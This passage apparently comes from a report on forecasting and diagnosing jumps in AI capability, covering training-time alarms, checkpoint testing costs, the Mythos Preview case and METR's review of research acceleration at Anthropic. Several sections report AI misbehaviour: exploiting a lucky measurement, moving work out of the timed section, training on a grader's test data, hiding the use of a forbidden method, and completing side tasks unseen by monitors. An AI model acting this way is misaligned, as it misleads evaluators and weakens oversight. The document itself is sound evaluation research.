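The rule sounds an alarm when the previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. The skill counts as present when repetition lowers the model's loss by at least 2 nats, which makes the correct symbol roughly seven times as probable. In the 30 normal runs, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm always came first, by a median of 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15% of the training up to that point. The order of the alarms across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which the runs learned the skill (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on the loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps before the skill appeared, when the jump had practically begun.

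Howe then turned each alarm into a forecast that the skill would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Howe used half of the normal runs to set the width of this interval, aiming for forecasts that would be right 90% of the time. The forecasts were right in all 15 of the remaining normal runs. For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule in a public record before training any new models and scored it once.

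| Test | What was new | Forecasts that were right | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | nothing | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | a different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | new learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

None of the 18 blocked runs reported with the paper's main result (the 15 original runs and three from the first blind test) caused a false alarm. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 15%.

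The intervals are impressive, but they improve on a baseline that was already good. Runs with the same settings differ so little that always predicting step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps.

Howe also tried to break the rule and succeeded twice. In a new "trap" language, looking at the previous word was useful in itself, so the previous-token head formed in all 10 blocked runs and the alarm was false every time. Howe fixed this by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the trap language and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe reports a total of 33 blocked runs without a false alarm, but that total uses the combined rule for the trap language.

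The fixed interval failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The gap between the alarm and the skill's emergence became 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm consistently came at about 84% of the time to emergence. The revised rule therefore multiplies the alarm time by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the start and end of the predicted interval. An alarm at step 5,000 predicts that the skill will emerge between steps 5,550 and 6,800, an interval about four times as wide as the original. The skill emerged within the revised interval in all five runs of the third blind test.

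The order of events is the same in public models, but they can't be used to test the forecast. In checkpoints of models with up to about a billion parameters, from three model families, the previous-token head always formed before induction. All five Pythia models that Howe examined learned induction at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens into training, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

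Howe's experiments were far removed from frontier agents. They used one consumer graphics card and models about 100,000 times smaller than GPT-3, released in 2020. Induction is also one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, and nobody knows the equivalent early sign for planning a cyberattack or running a research project. Most internal components in a frontier model probably serve many purposes, as the previous-token head did in the trap language, so false alarms would be a constant risk. Howe also tested a probe that required no knowledge of the mechanism, on models learning arithmetic. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in the confirmation test.

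Companies could still copy the method by training small models without the crucial data to learn how often an alarm sounds when the skill can't develop. If the 84% figure held at frontier scale, which is pure speculation, companies would get about nine days of warning before a skill that appeared 60 days into a training run.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model to reveal a coming skill

Snell and colleagues look further ahead, to models that nobody has trained yet. Their method uses fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of one task. A model that fails a task completely may succeed after fine-tuning, and the more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. They measured how this threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks, and extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model must be to do the task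 without fine-tuning:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the skill appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted to the data.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using only checkpoints of the smallest model, they predicted where the larger ones would begin to succeed on four benchmarks, and all four predictions fell within their target of 0.1 nats of loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how early the method works.

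| Benchmark | Subject | Range of the prediction, in training compute | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | grammar | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The last column converts the range to time using the *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure that training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year. Better training methods would shorten these times. Even so, five to 11 months would be far more warning than any signal within a single run can give.

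A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, calls the fourfold range a limitation because the method can't forecast the abilities of models that are orders of magnitude larger. OpenAI has made predictions across a thousandfold range for skills at which smaller models already have some success, but predicting the first success is harder.

The method has also had little testing on difficult tasks. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would start solving problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion. They also doubt that fine-tuning works as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The prediction depends only on pretraining loss, so it can't account for what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. The results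 of Zhao and colleagues raise a further problem, because a skill that depends on the random seed has no single threshold to predict.

### Reinforcement learning

Agents learn much of their skill at long tasks through reinforcement learning, where jumps have a simple cause. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing. Once a few succeed, training makes similar attempts more likely, which produces more successes to learn from.

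*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows how abrupt a sudden gain can be. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that it could not have seen the solutions before. At first, it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions did not help. Rewarding partial solutions raised the partial score at first, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. The researchers then took a model trained on partial rewards and rewarded it only for complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

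Anyone watching the partial score would have thought training had stalled. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) develops a theory of such plateaus and jumps, and notes that researchers have seen similar "aha moments" in larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The usual dashboards are designed for a different problem. According to Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, five measurements warn that a run is about to fail, typically 30 to 100 steps before the reward drops:

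- the randomness of the model's choices (entropy), which collapses when the model stops exploring
- the average reward and its spread within each group of attempts
- the distance between the model and its starting version
- the size of each update
- the share of outputs in the wrong format

Verma suggests intervening if, for example, entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. These lessons come from small and medium-sized models trained on a few chips, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. A more basic limitation is that all five are meant to catch failures. The average reward also shows progress on the training tasks, but not whether the model has picked up other skills. Research on forecasting also focuses on failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that uses training diagnostics to predict reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores without doing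 the task well.

The spread of rewards within a group could also give early warning of a new skill. The rewards have no spread when every attempt in the group fails, so the first groups with some spread contain the first successes. Sun and colleagues used 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each. If 0.1% of attempts succeeded, an average of fewer than one group per step would contain a success, compared with about seven if 1% succeeded. The two rates would look the same on a chart from 0% to 100%, but the number of groups with a success would rise almost tenfold. This method requires no extra tests because training already scores every attempt, but it works only for skills that the developers are deliberately training. A dangerous skill that develops as a side effect would need its own tests.

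### What it would cost to test every checkpoint

Testing every checkpoint has no standard price, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose a company gives each checkpoint six attempts at each of 228 tasks, the number in METR's January 2026 suite, for a total of 1,368 attempts per checkpoint. Suppose also that pretraining lasts 90 days, covers 20 trillion tokens and produces 150 checkpoints, about one every 14 hours. The table assumes a price of $10 per million tokens and a speed of 100 tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic needed to train on one, but uses chips less efficiently, so the estimate multiplies the computation for generating tokens by ten.

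| Average length of an attempt | Cost per checkpoint | Cost of 150 checkpoints | Share of pretraining compute | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | $1,400 | $0.2 million | 0.3% | 17 minutes |
| 1 million tokens | $14,000 | $2 million | 3% | 3 hours |
| 10 million tokens | $140,000 | $21 million | 34% | 28 hours |

Testing agents during training takes a manageable amount of compute for short and medium-length tasks but too much for very long ones, which are the tasks on which frontier agents are now improving. At 10 million tokens per attempt, results would also arrive about two checkpoints late, even if all attempts ran in parallel.

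During reinforcement learning, the comparison is more direct. With Sun and colleagues' settings, each training step involves 768 attempts, so a full test requires fewer attempts than two training steps. Testing every 50 steps would add about 4% to the number of attempts. If the test tasks were ten times as long as the training tasks, testing at that rate would add about 36% to the work of generating attempts.

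Pretraining checkpoints are also harder to test because they only continue text and can't yet work as agents. Each would first need a short round of fine-tuning. This takes little compute, but it can't reproduce months of reinforcement learning, so the test would underestimate the finished model's abilities. It would also miss later gains from better tools and more computing time per task.

Staff time is a tighter constraint than computing power. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per evaluation, nobody could evaluate 150 checkpoints in 90 days. Automatic scoring would have to come first. With 100 skills, 150 checkpoints and a 1% false alarm rate per test, it would produce 150 false alarms, or more than one a day. Repeating each suspicious test once with new attempts would leave one or two false alarms in total, if the errors were independent.

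A cheaper schedule would test every tenth checkpoint and, when a new skill appears, use binary search on the nine before it, as Baherwani and colleagues did. If each attempt uses a million tokens, 15 regular tests and up to four more to date one new skill would cost about $270,000 instead of $2 million. The search assumes that a model keeps a skill once learned, but Howe found that one small Pythia model lost much of its induction ability late in training. A new skill could also go unnoticed for up to six days, plus the time needed to run the test.

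## When scores jump, how can one tell what has changed?

A jump in scores, whether at a checkpoint or on release day, can come from a better training method, a larger computing budget or a leaked answer key. These causes call for different responses, but one can't tell them apart from the score alone. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case so far. Anthropic, Epoch AI, METR and the UK government all tested it, and Anthropic has since placed five later models on the same scale. The results suggest a real gain, equal to about five months of progress overall and more in some skills. Anthropic's models then improved at roughly the old pace until at least September 2026.

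### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A reader quoted figures from a later system card in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. In those figures, a line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

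The jump is better established than the speed-up Anthropic calculated from it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that in Anthropic's highest estimate, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second slope depends on two models announced 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9 instead of 4.3. The announcement date is also a poor guide to when the ability arrived, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. When Anthropic repeated the analysis with other data and methods, the size of the speed-up varied significantly.

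Todd cites an outside estimate that puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, close to the industry-wide trend. That estimate may be slightly too high, because Anthropic had apparently anchored its own scale to the wrong version of an older model. Both results could still be right, because Anthropic's models had been lagging on the public scale, so the same score could be a jump for Anthropic but ordinary progress for the industry.

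Tests of single skills showed more clearly what had changed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports "continued improvement" on short hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulation, in at least one of ten attempts.

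Finding flaws is a separate skill, and no unsaturated benchmark measures it. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had just launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software, so much of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, which leaves the practical gain unclear. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would show how much of the gain comes from the new model's skill rather than from greater spending.

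### Seven explanations and how to test them

| Possible cause | Test | Evidence on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | See whether the next models keep the gain | Later models of the same class kept it |
| Larger model | Train two sizes with the same method | High price suggests greater size; Opus 4.7 was on the old trend |
| Better training method | Train two models of one size with the old and new methods | Anthropic credits human research but keeps the details secret |
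| Training on the tested skills | Use new tasks in an unfamiliar format | Gain largest in coding and cybersecurity; no decisive test |
| More computing at run time | Give old and new models the same budget | Some scores were still rising at the limit |
| Choice of benchmarks | Recalculate the index with other benchmarks | Size of the bend changes a lot |
| AI-assisted research | See whether each new model pulls further ahead | None did up to September |

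Model size and training method are the hardest to separate. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview fits the trend after accounting for its size and the time since the previous release, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break in itself. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, from which Todd infers that it is about five times larger. It was also among the first models trained on a new generation of chips, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

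The model's training compute may not have been unusual for the industry. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an outside guess of about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly where the long-term trend would put a frontier model at that date. In that case, extra compute would explain the jump mainly if Anthropic's earlier models had used less compute than the trend predicts. Only Anthropic could test this cleanly, by varying model size and training method separately. That would be very expensive at full scale, but a series of smaller models would show how much the new method adds at each size.

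The choice of benchmarks can explain much of the disagreement between the two indexes. Suppose a model is 8 points ahead of the trend in coding and on the trend in everything else. An index that is three-quarters coding would put it about 6 points ahead, and one that is one-quarter coding would put it about 2 points ahead. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. It also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so those few largely determined the score.

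A model can speed up AI research only once it exists, so Mythos Preview's score could reflect help from earlier models but not from Mythos Preview itself. If Mythos Preview then made research much faster, its successors' scores should rise further and further above the earlier trend.

### What later models showed

Two models on the old trend soon followed Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered the first, Opus 4.7, which scored only 1 point above the old line. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its size. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either. Neither result is much evidence for or against a new slope, because both models belonged to a cheaper class and Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from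 it.

Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gave it 161.3 points, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is a pace of about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, put the new model 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after another 84 days, a pace of about 11 points a year. (Scores from different system cards aren't comparable. Anthropic refits the whole index each time, and between June and September the score of Mythos 5 itself fell by almost 2 points.)

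The two steps add up to 4.9 points in 147 days. The old slope would have given 5.5 points over that time, and a doubled slope would have given 11. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a "one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

The data support that reading but are not conclusive. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169, and it may be too narrow because Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method produces only about half as much spread as standard resampling. However, some errors affect all recent models equally, so they cancel out when models are compared.

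Opus 5, released in July, complicates the size explanation. It scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5, and Anthropic noted that it was the first Opus model above the old trend. If size alone had caused the jump, a cheaper class of model should have stayed on the trend, unless Anthropic had enlarged that class too. A training method that Anthropic first used in Mythos Preview and later applied to Opus would fit better, but this is an inference from the scores. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive".

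A single jump in April doesn't rule out a later change in the rate of improvement. In August, Anthropic reported early signs of a possible acceleration and warned that its indicators lag. METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled also covers newer, unreleased models.

### How scores can rise without a general gain

Small samples are the simplest cause of a jump. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If one model completes 5 of 14 such tasks and its successor completes 7, the score rises from 36% to 50%. The formula behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, converts that rise to 0.59 units of capability, or about 13 months of progress at the usual pace. But even if the two models were equally capable, the second would complete at least two more tasks than the first over a quarter of the time.

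Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index allow anywhere from one attempt to 16, so a score means little unless the number of attempts stays fixed. Agents can also exploit luck by repeating a measurement and keeping the best result. While speeding up a piece of code for a user, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on unchanged code. It recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, even though it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

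Leaked answers are easier to check for. Testers can remove every problem that a model might have memorised and see whether it still leads. *Section 6*, hugobowne's summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, reports that Mythos Preview's coding gains held up however strictly Anthropic set this filter. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, because it could not resolve doubts about leaked answers.

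Models can also cheat during the test. When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos Preview moved the real work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and excluded the attempts. Counting them would have given the new model an advantage over its predecessors unrelated to skill at the task.

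Training aimed at a particular kind of test raises ability too, but only in a narrow area. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier models at a contest to train a small language model quickly, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on two tests that depend more on judgment and open-ended reasoning. A gain like this matters for AI research, where much of the work is optimisation, but it's weak evidence of a general jump.

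Many attempts can amount to only a few independent tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at attacking an old version of Firefox's code, starting from 50 groups of crashes. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than older models, so the gain was real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without the two bugs than with them, perhaps because it had been spending its time on bugs it could recognise but not exploit. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably.

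### How tests can miss a real gain

The opposite error usually comes from weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, better tools, more computing power or extra training. One Anthropic test has models speed up a program for AI chips. Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Mythos Preview made it 399 times as fast with the standard scaffold. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to 8 hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours.

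With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 already showed this ability two months before Mythos Preview was released. Anyone who used only the standard scaffold would have dated the jump to Mythos Preview. The system card gives no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so one can't tell how much of the jump came from the new model.

Saturated tests and early checkpoints can also hide gains. Some commentators judged GPT-5.5 to be as good as Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Epoch AI traced this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of its 898 real software flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so a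 score of 60% may be almost perfect.

Some models don't always use the ability they have. On the task of speeding up AI training, Opus 4.8 averaged 33 times the original speed, compared with 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In the transcripts, it typically stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic inferred that it had the ability but used it less consistently. For dangerous skills, the best attempts matter more than the average, because an attacker can keep trying.

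A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5 or, in September, by Mythos 5.1. But an early version of Mythos Preview once obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method and then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Such cover-ups were extremely rare, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final model.

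Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Of the models Anthropic has examined, Mythos 5.1 is among the best at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, so monitors that read a model's reasoning could miss more than they used to. A separate check is to fine-tune the model on a few good solutions. If its score then rises sharply, it probably already had the ability.

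### A diagnostic procedure

When a score jumps, the first step is to rerun the old and new models with the same tools, hardware and budget. For example, Anthropic's training task ran on whatever processor was available until June 2026, when Anthropic standardized the processor and ran about 30 attempts per model. Mythos Preview's result rose from 42 to 61, while Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 30 to 31. Mythos Preview's result therefore went from 1.4 times the older model's to twice, which means the faulty test had hidden part of the gain. Another bug had limited models that can handle a million tokens of text to 200,000.

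If the jump persists, testers should try the model on tasks it can't have seen, written after its training cutoff and kept private. Some should test familiar skills in unfamiliar formats. If a 20-point gain on the public test shrinks to 5 points on equally hard new tasks, most of the gain was probably specific to the public test.

Then they should compare skills one by one. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically tied on the AECI, but Anthropic's results for individual tasks differ widely:

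| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI training, harder version | 8 times | 14 times |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 431 times | 449 times |
| Writing a compiler: tests passed | 85% | 81% |
| Forecasting: error (lower is better) | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Designing 30 proteins in 24 hours | 30 | 17 in one run, none in another |

In the protein task, an early version of Opus 5 got stuck in long checks of its own work. Someone worried about faster AI research would look at the top row, and someone worried about biological weapons would look at the bottom row, since the overall index would mislead them both.

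Testing models with different amounts of compute helps distinguish a new ability from a way of doing the same work with less compute. The table shows invented success rates for an old model and two possible successors.

| Budget per task | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 million tokens | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million tokens | 30% | 40% | 60% |

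Model A matches the old model with a tenth of the tokens. Model B does no better than the old model on a small token budget but much better on a large one, so a test limited to 1 million tokens would miss the change. The old model's score triples between the top and bottom rows, so a company could report a jump by quietly raising the token budget without improving the model. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's cybersecurity scores were still rising at the token limit they used, so those scores are a lower bound on what the model can do.

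Reading transcripts takes the most staff time, but it uncovered the timing trick, the two Firefox bugs and the early stopping of Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses automatic checks to flag suspicious attempts, and people review every top-scoring attempt. Testers should also read a sample of failures, since a broken tool or a refusal can lower the score in the same way as a lack of ability.

These steps can establish within weeks whether a gain is real and which skills it covers, but only later models can show whether it will continue.

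### Agents that improve without a new model

Some agents store notes, skills or code from earlier tasks and reuse them later. Their abilities can change while the underlying model stays the same, so a monitor that tests only new models could miss the change. Rising scores don't prove that these agents have gained a new ability, either. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three such agents, all built on the same model, teach themselves Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins.

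All three agents stored new material, changed how they played and improved on at least one measure. The first agent wrote itself notes, and its share of good moves on positions from real games rose from 8% to between 9% and 10%. It had only learned to make fewer illegal moves, and the share of good moves among its legal ones didn't improve.

The second agent wrote small programs for attack and defence. It learned to build a row of four stones with both ends open, which normally guarantees a win, and did so in all 20 test games, up from none. But each time it then blocked its opponent instead of placing the fifth stone, because its main program called the defensive skill first.

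The third agent, which rewrote its own code, did develop a real skill. The share of positions it handled well rose from 49% to about 70% by its third version, based on the counts of positions gained and lost. The share only fell after that, to 63% in the last version. Yet the score that guided the rewriting more than doubled between the first version and the last.

Ban and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they replayed the same positions with and without the stored material. This is easy in Gomoku because a program can judge each move. For agents that do office or research work, testers could save dated copies of the stored material and run the same private tasks with the current version, an older copy and none. They would need to repeat this after a set amount of use, because no release date marks the change.

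## What can be measured only inside an AI company?

An agent that keeps learning has no release date to mark its improvement, and neither does a model that a company builds only for its own staff. Outsiders can't test such a model or see whether the company's research has sped up, even though faster research would probably change its training methods months before it changed any public score. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR look at both. METR used that access to estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence secret, and the public indicators range from a modest speed-up to a twelvefold one.

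### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. According to the extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz published, Anthropic's data included:

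- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the past efficiency of its training methods, and the computing power it used for each kind of training
- headcounts, and records of which staff had produced which advances
- lines of code, staff surveys and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on many topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met often with the team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

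The main measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 14 points a year, the new one is about 27, with an interval of 21 to 39. METR's overall judgement is similar but less certain, a doubling with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Members of the team disagreed, though most accepted the doubling.

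The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR's summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, lists other possible errors in both directions. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

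METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but steady growth contributes to progress in both periods, so it can't explain the difference between them. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

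If the pace of Anthropic's research rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied that 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up the development of further AI, would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than a doubling. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the total speed-up was 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3.

METR had expected progress to slow as easy improvements ran out and the remaining ones took more work. But it saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this assessment. New information changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the 11 weeks, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's final view.

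### What unreleased models add

Anthropic trained three models in 2026 that the public could not test but METR could include in the assessment, where they are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

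The increase of 0.2 is small compared with the interval, but it matters for the shape of the trend. Suppose the only change had been Mythos Preview's jump of 5.8 points, halfway through a year in which scores otherwise rose by the usual 13.6 points. The year's total gain would be 1.4 times the normal amount. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would tilt to meet the jump. It would be about 1.5 to 1.6 times as steep as before, depending on how the analyst fits it, so a single lucky jump could produce most of an estimate of 1.7.

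But a single jump affects the estimate less as the series gets longer. If progress had returned to its old pace after one jump, each further month should have lowered the estimate. Instead, the new models raised it. Two separate jumps might still explain this, and three models over about three months are too little data to rule that out.

Outsiders had little chance of seeing this in the summer. On August 14 Anthropic published a risk report that revealed Model 2 and described it as more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In the report, which covered the situation on July 15, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less sure of this judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

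METR also reviewed that risk report, along with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published its review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date the risk report describes. At a doubled pace, 16 weeks would bring as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

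Anthropic and METR may disagree less than it seems, because Anthropic's statement was about AI's contribution to progress and METR's doubling is about how fast the models are improving overall. If AI research acceleration is 1.7, Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled the company's pace could still have been true in October. Anyone comparing such figures has to check which of the two they measure.

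### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

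Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument for hiding the methods, but a weaker one for hiding growth rates. If competitors read that training efficiency was improving, say, 1.8 times as fast as in 2024, they would learn that a speed-up is possible, which they already know, but not how to achieve it.

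Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI, because many of its benchmarks are internal. They also can't test the 80% estimate or the claim that no bottleneck is in sight. A second team with the same access might well reach different numbers, since METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

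METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, so it had a commercial interest in how its progress looked. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under its own safety policy. Mowshowitz would go further and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

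### How much research does more code produce?

The public indicators are easier to check but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

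Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the result, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for research. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

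This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They might instead code less, because AI does it quickly and other work has become the bottleneck, or code more, because an hour of coding now achieves so much. Which happens depends on how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and it is low for left and right shoes and high for butter and margarine. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise would imply at different elasticities.

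| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding itself | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
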